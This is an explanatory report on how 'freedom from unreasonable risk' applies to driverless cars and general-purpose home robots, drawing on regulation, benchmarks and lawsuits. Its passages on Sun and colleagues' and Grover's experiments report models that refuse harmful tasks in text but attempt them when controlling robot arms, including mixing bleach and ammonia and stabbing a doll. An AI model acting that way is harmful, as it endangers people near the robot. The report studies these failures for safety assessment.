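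Nobody has a settled way to turn "competent and careful" into numbers. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt, in which expert assessors sit in on drives and judge how well the person drives. Researchers then look for the range of behaviour the assessors accept, for example in how much distance a driver keeps from the car in front. So far the method has a proof of concept for following another car on a highway. Extending it to junctions, cyclists and the driving habits of every European country would take much more work.

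A human benchmark can also be too lenient, because machines can do things that people cannot. The Cruise car's first impact with the woman in San Francisco would have been excusable under that benchmark, although a computer could have braked in time.

For some manoeuvres the EU regulation avoids this by setting a requirement that no human could meet. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

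t = v / 2b + r + s / 2,

where v is the closing speed, b the braking rate, r the time needed to begin emergency braking and s the time for the brakes to build up to full force. (The formula reproduces the regulation's published values.) For a car with belted passengers, b is 6 m/s², r is 0.1 seconds and s is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds. A driver who took a full second to react would need 2.54. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

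### What a lower total can hide

Koopman and Widen argue that a car can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable. In one of their hypothetical cases, driverless cars halve all road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. With invented starting figures, the result looks like this:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 |
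| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

These cars clearly satisfy positive risk balance. But they would make people in vehicles safer while putting pedestrians at greater risk, and many of those pedestrians would gain nothing in return. A similar problem arises if a driving system reduces deaths overall but kills more of the police officers and paramedics who work at the roadside.

The second problem is that crash statistics leave out some harms. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured someone, but they delayed and distracted crews. A car that stops in the road because its software cannot determine how to proceed lowers its own risk of a crash. If it blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, the death does not appear in the car's crash record.

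Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country. Residents could object to this pattern even if none of the incidents was serious.

Other incidents that Koopman and Widen collected show how much human drivers do besides avoiding collisions. Robotaxis dragged fallen power lines and emergency barrier tape down a street, and one drove through a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. A group of them stopped when concertgoers in another part of the city overloaded the phone network. One entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its siren and lights on. Another followed a bendy bus, tracked only the front half and drove into the back half.

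Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make mistakes like these too. However, an overloaded phone network can stop a whole fleet, whereas one driver's mistake does not spread to other drivers.

Their third example is the driving system whose developers programmed it to roll through stop signs. Suppose a study found that rolling stops make the roads safer overall by preventing rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still regard the system as an unreasonable risk, because a company had chosen to automate breaking the law. If such a car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect at a stop sign, the company could also be liable for negligence.

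The pedestrian example is the strongest of the three because it holds even if the statistics are perfect. Analysts could partly answer the fire crew example by estimating, in principle, the deaths caused by delays and adding them to the total. The stop sign example is less clear because, if rolling stops saved lives, one could conclude that the traffic law should change, though legislators would have to decide that.

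### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose changing the definition. Instead of looking for the design x with the lowest total risk R(x), engineers would look for one that satisfies every constraint on a list:

g₁(x) ≤ c₁, g₂(x) ≤ c₂, and so on.

A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. AUR and positive risk balance can each be a constraint. Others might cap the risk to an individual or to a group such as pedestrians, and some may not be numerical. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all of them. A good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another, so the cars that double pedestrian deaths would fail despite the 500 lives they save.

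The proposal also widens the older definitions of loss and risk. Loss would include "negative societal externalities", such as a blocked fire engine. Risk would cover patterns of losses as well as single ones, and consequences would be weighted by their importance to the people affected.

Engineers could apply many constraints without modelling a whole city. For example, a robotaxi would have to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if its software estimates that a collision is unlikely. It would also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi has just got stuck. Rules like these are much easier to write and test than an estimate of how many patients die because an ambulance arrived late.

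The list of constraints is the weak point of this proposal. Koopman and Widen want developers to identify everyone who might suffer a loss, but they do not explain whose demands become binding or what happens when two constraints conflict. For example, residents may want robotaxis to pull over at once for a fire engine, while cyclists want them to stay out of the bike lane. The vagueness of "valid societal moral concepts" therefore remains, because people can still dispute which constraints belong on the list.

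Still, an explicit list would improve on current American practice. Few federal vehicle standards cover how an automated system drives, so for a driverless car already on the road, AUR can mean little more than that the car is not dangerous enough to recall.

### Three replies

Favarò and colleagues call choosing between total harm and behaviour in single events a "false choice", because a developer needs evidence of both. They also reject the idea that the two sides represent rival moral theories, one based on outcomes and the other on principles. Waymo's criteria for vulnerable road users, impeded progress and rules of the road cover all three of Koopman and Widen's examples.

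This is a good answer to the charge that Waymo looks only at averages, although Koopman and Widen found that both Waymo and Cruise publicly promoted positive risk balance as their main criterion. It leaves open the harder question of what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. If a new version halves the predicted injury rate but stops in front of fire engines twice as often, Waymo's Safety Board has to choose without a published rule, whereas a constraint would settle the matter in advance.

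Another reply is that no new definition is needed. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts, which surely include fairness and respect for the law, so a car that doubles pedestrian deaths already poses an unreasonable risk. On this broad reading, AUR includes every constraint that matters.

Koopman and Widen answer that companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. They also think a standard should state its meaning explicitly. The EU regulation supports them, because it defines unreasonable risk by comparing overall risk and leaves out fairness and law. The broad reading is also a poor fit for the case of the blocked fire engine, because ISO 26262 covers only injuries from malfunctions, and the car stopped as designed.

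The last reply is that constraints can lead to more deaths. A rule that pedestrian deaths must not rise would keep the cars in the table off the road, and 500 more people would die each year. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints may reduce a system's benefits, or even its overall safety.

How much this matters depends on the constraint. Pulling over for a fire engine delays passengers by a few seconds. The rule about pedestrians could prevent the cars from saving hundreds of lives, and anyone who proposes it should admit this. Regulators could avoid both a ban and 200 extra pedestrian deaths by allowing the cars first on roads where they are no worse for pedestrians, then adding roads as engineers improve them. That would save some of the 500 lives immediately without putting pedestrians at greater risk.

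### What European law adds

The EU definition of unreasonable risk is a simple comparison, but the regulation adds requirements much like Koopman and Widen's constraints. A fully automated vehicle must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and interact safely with police and emergency workers. If a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics, a restriction the German commission had also proposed. It may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace in plain view.

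A car that failed these requirements would not get approval, no matter how few people it killed. But the requirements don't limit how a fleet distributes harm, so the cars that double pedestrian deaths could still pass if each car avoided pedestrians in the required tests.

The manufacturer must declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and an approval authority checks the supporting argument and runs tests. If the authority is satisfied, the residual risk legally counts as acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety.

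Under the scheme in force since 2022, manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Supporting the suggested criterion of 10⁻⁷ would require 30 million hours without a death. If 1,500 vehicles worked 12 hours a day, they would need about four and a half years to complete those hours. The cap therefore limits the harm from a mistaken approval, but it also limits the evidence that could reveal the mistake.

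The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the cap for one use, automated valet parking. A car that parks itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. This requirement is not based on how well a human drives. It is feasible because a slow car can nearly always stop, but no car could meet a similar rule on a motorway.

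### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the central principle of the January draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A system must meet both conditions, so matching a good driver is not enough.

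Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their tests and simulations are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and monitor its performance after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley describes the safety case as the draft's "center of gravity". According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass-fail tests.

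The rules do not specify how good a competent and careful driver is. In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a driver or define the behaviour expected of one. A related proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that no approach is presumed better than another. This flexibility makes sense while there is no settled measure, but it lets the company seeking approval propose the benchmark for its own car.

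The forum voted twice because countries belong to two different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. A lenient authority could therefore admit a car to many countries at once. The 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, has no such provision.

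Neither vote made the rules binding immediately. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, to the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement. Under the treaty notice, it will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

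The vote does not by itself change United States law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and may decide that it cannot. Until NHTSA completes that process, federal law does not require a driverless car to match a competent and careful driver.

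## What would the principle require of general-purpose robots among people?

A driverless car has one job, and its developers can list the roads and weather it will drive in. Companies have begun to sell humanoid robots that take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out at home. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product liability lawyer, lists Unitree's R1 at $4,900 and 1X Technologies' NEO at $20,000. Applying AUR to these robots means judging the risk of actions that nobody listed in advance.

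### Clearing a table with a toddler in the room

Suppose a parent tells a home robot to clear the table. A kitchen knife and a hot frying pan are on it, and a toddler is playing nearby. Engineers following ISO 26262 would start by describing the function, but "clear the table" leaves open where things should go, in what order, and whether to wait until the child has left. The robot can also hurt someone while doing exactly what the parent asked, so the engineers have to include hazards without a malfunction, as ISO 21448 does. If they borrowed the severity, exposure and controllability scales from ISO 26262, their ratings might look like this. (All of them are illustrative.)

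| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bumps an adult with a plastic bowl | 0 | 4 | 1 | (zero on one scale) | QM |
| Robot carries the knife into an adult's path | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Robot carries the knife into the toddler's path | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Robot puts the pan down near an edge and the toddler pulls it over | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |

The robot's arm may make the same movement in the first three rows. A car's severity rating depends mostly on its speed and what it hits, but the robot's depends on what it is holding and who is near. A knife at table height is level with a toddler's face and an adult's hip. Limits on the arm's force and its distance from people would restrain the arm, but they would not prevent the accident in the last row, which happens after the robot has let go.

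Exposure is harder to rate. Engineers can divide situations too finely even more easily than with cars, because 200 household objects, 20 places to put them and 10 arrangements of people make 40,000 combinations. They could avoid this by grouping the combinations into classes such as "hot object within a child's reach", but they would still have to decide whose exposure counts. A knife near a toddler may be uncommon (E2) when averaged over all the homes that buy the robot, which gives ASIL B. In a family with a toddler, it may happen at every meal (E4), which gives ASIL D. The second rating seems right, because that child bears the risk.

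Exposure also depends on the robot's own choices. A car encounters pedestrians whatever its software does, but the robot can wait until the child has gone before picking up the knife.

The controllability scale assumes an average driver. At home, an adult can step away from a knife held by a robot, but a toddler may reach for it. A parent across the room might take two seconds to notice and shout, and a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time. The Mondaq article suggests that manufacturers may have to warn buyers that a robot cannot reliably tell a child from an adult. If a robot cannot, engineers should rate controllability on the assumption that anyone in the room could be a toddler.

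The safety goals can also conflict. If a hot pan is within a child's reach, "never carry a hot pan near a child" requires the robot to leave the pan alone, while "never leave a hot pan within a child's reach" requires the robot to move it. The robot should first ask the parent to take the child out of the room. The analysis is therefore useful even when its ratings are doubtful, because it reveals a precaution that is easy to take and test.

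### What driverless cars have and home robots lack

Driverless cars have a bounded operational design domain (ODD). A robot maker could likewise limit its product to a few tasks in homes without small children, but much of the appeal of a general-purpose robot is that it has no such limits.

Some developers exclude dangerous uses in their terms instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a system that plans robots' actions, tells users not to use the system where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That seems to include a kitchen with a hot pan and a toddler in it. The restriction is prudent, but the robot maker still has to show that the risk is reasonable.

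Cars also have crash statistics per mile. For homes, the closest equivalent is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, in which about 100 American hospitals report some 500,000 injuries a year. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used its descriptions of accidents to build a safety test. The reports include injuries such as a child burning a hand on a pan, but not how often parents clear a table near a child without an accident, so they can't provide a rate comparable to crashes per mile.

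General-purpose robots also have no settled human comparator. Regulators can compare a self-driving car with a competent and careful driver, and a driving licence sets at least a minimum standard, but people need no licence for chores such as clearing a table. A robot could be compared with an attentive parent, a tired parent or a teenage babysitter, and a family might accept a mistake from a parent that it would not accept from a product.

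NHTSA has decades of experience deciding when a pattern of crashes amounts to a defect. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of household goods, but it has no comparable record of judging a learned policy's behavior. According to the Mondaq article, no coherent American framework covers home humanoids, because existing rules were written for robot vacuum cleaners and robot arms.

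### Task success

Many of the new robots run on a robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on varied data and adapt to many tasks and robot bodies. A common type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one that can control an entire humanoid. Google DeepMind can adapt a smaller version to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

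The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* puts these models' typical published success rates in controlled benchmarks at around 80% to 90%. The rates depend heavily on how a person phrases the request. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a model called π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 real trials of simple requests, such as putting a doll in a basket, but failed all 20 trials that required general knowledge, such as picking out the thing a child sleeps with. The researchers' own system, Pigey, succeeded in all 40. However, each task had only five trials, so a perfect score on one task is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

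Some benchmarks also give credit for partial progress. According to *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, a policy called DreamZero completed only 4.85% of the tabletop tasks but had a progress score of 34.21, because policies often manage the early steps and fail at the precise final ones. Progress scores are useful to developers, but partial progress can be more dangerous than none. A robot that drops a hot pan after carrying it most of the way could burn someone, yet it has made more progress than one that never picks the pan up.

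*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to the table example, with seven simulated household tasks that include meal delivery and cleaning up. It scores success, completion and efficiency. Efficiency depends on how many actions the robot attempts, so an extra trip to keep a pan away from a toddler could lower the robot's score.

More thorough testing can reveal where policies fail. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that evaluations can mask critical failures, and proposes choosing the most informative conditions for each new trial. The researchers checked the method against more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks. The same approach could find the lighting or pan handles that make a robot drop things, if testers record drops.

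*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a broader review, assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers validated against experts' assessments. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in only a few areas. Factories are also easier settings for robots than homes, because employers can train the people who work near the robots.

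### Recognising danger

Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that tests whether models understand physical danger. They used generative models to turn hospital reports into short written scenarios and realistic videos. They also generated images to test whether models stay within a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift. People labelled the answers, and the researchers removed cases where the labellers disagreed. The results are for the leading models as of September 2025.

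| Part | Cases | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 texts | Choose the likeliest injury from four options | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Injury | Same texts | Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | 74% correct for the best models |
| Video | 287 videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
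| Constraints | 164 images | Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were better at naming a danger than at judging what to do about it. They did worse with video than with text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, which matters because a robot has to notice the toddler through a camera. Some weaknesses may be easy to reduce. After the researchers trained a robotics model on just 200 additional examples, it broke the stated limits less often than any of the major models.

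Newer systems have improved. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this model stops a humanoid when a person is near and resumes work once the area is clear. It also identifies key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would pour about 48 millilitres too much. The model correctly identified which of five stages of completion a task had reached 57.4% of the time.

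Google DeepMind has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. The robot at the table needs these abilities. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that passing such a test does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. This is right because a model that behaves well in one kitchen may control a faster arm with a worse camera in another.

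### Knowing better and doing it anyway

A model that recognises a danger in conversation may still create it when controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary, such as putting a can, which held compressed air, on a burner.

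The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% of the time when the models controlled the position of a simulated robot's gripper. Telling them what the objects were made no real difference (18%). On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials when controlling the gripper's position, and three of them refused in 41% of 252 trials when setting the joint angles instead.

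Sun and colleagues read the robots' transcripts to find out why. Often the model had misidentified the object. In other trials it identified the object but did not think through the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, but tried to pour them into one cup in 18 of those 21. Models went along with the burner task in 174 runs and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models named these dangers in text.

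The experiment used only one wording for each task, and the stabbing task involved a doll, so complying hurt nobody. It also had general-purpose models control a robot directly, whereas the Physical AI Safety Institute says that developers usually adapt a model for robot control first. The results therefore do not give a refusal rate for products on sale, but they do show that a good safety score in conversation is weak evidence that the same model will be safe in a robot.

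Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested a simple remedy, which was to ask the model whether it would carry out an instruction. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm and received harmful instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket", it attempted the task in all 15 trials. It completed four and failed the rest because it was clumsy, not because it was cautious. When Grover showed it the opening camera images from the same trials and asked whether it would comply, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless controls.

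Developers should probably add such a check, since it requires only one extra question. It would help less with "clear the table", which doesn't name a dangerous object or say where to put it, as all of Grover's instructions did. Before the toddler comes in, the model could reasonably agree to the task, and Grover did not test dangers that appear partway through a task.

### From a score to a rate of harm

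To estimate harm, developers need several quantities that these benchmarks do not measure. For the table, a simple version is

injuries per year = tasks × chance of a dangerous situation × chance of a dangerous action × chance of injury.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot clears the table 1,000 times a year. The toddler is within reach of something dangerous one time in 50, the robot acts dangerously in one in 100 of those cases, and one dangerous action in 20 injures the child. That gives 0.01 injuries a year per family, or 100 a year among 10,000 families.

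A benchmark can provide evidence about only the third factor. ASIMOV-2.0's evidence is indirect because the models it tests answer questions instead of moving anything. The researchers also rebalanced the injury types so that common ones would not dominate, which improves coverage of rare dangers but means the scores don't reflect how often each danger occurs in a home.

The factors can also affect one another. Suppose an update halves the chance of a dangerous action, and parents who hear about it start leaving their child alone with the robot. If the child is now within reach of something dangerous one time in ten, injuries among the 10,000 families rise from 100 to 250 a year, even though the robot scores better. Developers could detect this only by recording how people use the robot at home, along with every injury and near miss.

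### One policy in ten thousand homes

Ten thousand robots with the same policy may all make the same mistake, whereas 10,000 parents clearing tables make different mistakes on different days. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, or even as human-shaped. A fleet running that model could make the same error in every home.

The figures in this comparison of two fleets of 10,000 robots are also invented. In the first fleet, each robot independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hurting someone on any day. In the second, the robots hurt nobody except on one day in 1,000, when a shared trigger, such as a faulty update, makes one robot in 100 hurt someone.

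| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Typical pattern | One injury every ten days | 100 injuries in one day, every 2.7 years |
| Chance that a 30-day trial of the whole fleet has no injuries | 5% | 97% |

Each family faces the same average risk in both fleets, so a limit on individual risk cannot distinguish them. The trial is also much less informative for the second fleet. The trial's 300,000 robot-days are enough to rule out the injury rate with 95% confidence if failures are independent, but if failures share a trigger, there are only 30 chances for it to occur, however many robots take part.

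Releasing an update to a few robots first, as Waymo can do with its cars, limits the damage if the update is faulty. It does not help when something new in the environment causes the failure, such as a popular new toy that every robot mistakes for rubbish. Differences between homes will keep some faults from affecting every robot, and once engineers understand a fault they can correct it in the whole fleet at once. But a safety case that multiplies one robot's test results by the size of the fleet needs evidence that the robots fail independently.

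### Injuries and disputes so far

In the best-known dispute about humanoids, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company after it dismissed him. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that the company gutted a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false.

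If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, ordinary functional safety already covers it. Gruendel's claim about the safety plan would matter more to a safety case, because a safety case depends on the company doing what it promised.

A lawsuit over a wheeled delivery robot shows how hard it can be to establish who caused an injury. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant at Arizona State University is suing Starship Technologies over an incident in 2023. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* adds that, according to the complaint, the robot suddenly reversed and knocked down the attendant, who was 73. She is also suing an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her.

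The same question could arise in homes. According to the Mondaq article, NEO is about 60% to 70% autonomous, and a remote operator in a virtual reality headset handles the rest. If such a robot injures few people, its operators deserve part of the credit, so its record would be weak evidence that a later version would be safe without them.

### Standards and law in late 2026

The standard that applies to a humanoid depends on where it works. For homes, the main one is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. It requires designers to keep the risk from wrong autonomous decisions at an acceptable level, which is close to AUR without the restriction to malfunctions. But it predates robot foundation models and has no method for showing that a learned policy meets this requirement. ISO has since worked on a revision that covers service robots more broadly.

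ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots that would become unstable without power, including those on two legs. When BSI presented the proposal for the standard, it said existing standards did not cover the hazards of such robots in industry. According to ISO, the text was a committee draft by June 2026, an early stage at which national members comment. DIN lists a project, begun in March, to adopt it as a European standard. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. Its published scope does not mention learned behaviour.

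As adopted in 2023, the EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It also requires machines with such behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. A robot's learned table-clearing policy might avoid the independent assessment if its weights are frozen, since it arguably no longer evolves, or if a separate layer performs the safety functions. The rule about a defined task is a poor fit for a robot that will attempt any task its owner requests.

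The EU's AI Act adds further duties. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, complain that the overlap between the two laws creates confusing requirements. According to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), amendments in June 2026 postponed some of the AI Act's obligations to December 2027 or August 2028. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that make producers strictly liable for defective software and AI. These rules will help injured people get compensation, but they do not define in advance how safe a robot has to be.

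Courts applying American product liability law consider whether a product's design is unreasonably dangerous. The Mondaq article raises the question of what counts as the design if a robot keeps learning after its sale. Manufacturers could make this question easier to answer by freezing each version of the robot's policy and keeping a copy, so that a court could at least examine the version running when the injury occurred.

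### Adapt the old methods or find new ones?

Many safety engineers think established methods carry over to general-purpose robots. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers must supplement existing safety processes to handle autonomy but need not replace them. In their approach, engineers start with where the machine will work, because the same humanoid poses different hazards in a retirement home and a factory. They then identify hazardous scenarios, define how the machine should stay safe in them, and plan for when it leaves its intended conditions. In one step, they look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the machine understood its surroundings perfectly, such as carrying a knife past a toddler it has correctly recognised.

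A panel of automotive and robotics specialists reached a similar view, as Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Embodied AI in Action*. Its members wanted to keep hazard analysis, traceability and layers of protection, and extend them to cover data and changes in performance over time. They also recommended defining a robot's operating limits early and treating readiness for use as a separate milestone from a successful demonstration.

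The opposing view is that robots need a different kind of assurance because their choice of actions is open-ended. Perlo and colleagues argue that current robot rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that learn continuously, and call for mandatory testing and certification. The Physical AI Safety Institute wants more research on understanding and controlling what robot foundation models do internally. It expects companies to fix frequent failures, because customers would not accept them, and worries more about robots that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm.

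The two sides disagree mainly about whether engineers can identify enough of the hazards in advance. McDermid and colleagues think engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, and acknowledge that engineers must ask whether they have enough scenarios. The list of scenarios may eventually stop growing for a delivery robot on a fixed route, but owners of a robot that accepts any instruction keep adding to it.

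Existing methods can manage part of this problem. Engineers do not need a separate rule for every object if they can group objects by hazardous physical properties, such as heat, sharpness and weight, and limit how the robot handles each group near people. These limits would cover the knife and the pan, but not the wrong drink for a care-home resident, or bleach and ammonia, which are dangerous to mix even though each is safe to carry. For those dangers, developers need evidence about the robot's choices from trials on a real robot, using instructions that do not make the danger obvious.

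Manufacturers can start by selling robots with fewer permissions, which makes the safety problem smaller. A robot that loads a dishwasher only after an adult has confirmed that no child is in the kitchen has something like an operational design domain, and engineers could write a conventional safety case for it. They could then add tasks one at a time as evidence accumulates. The robot would be less useful at first, and owners would have to put up with it refusing some tasks.
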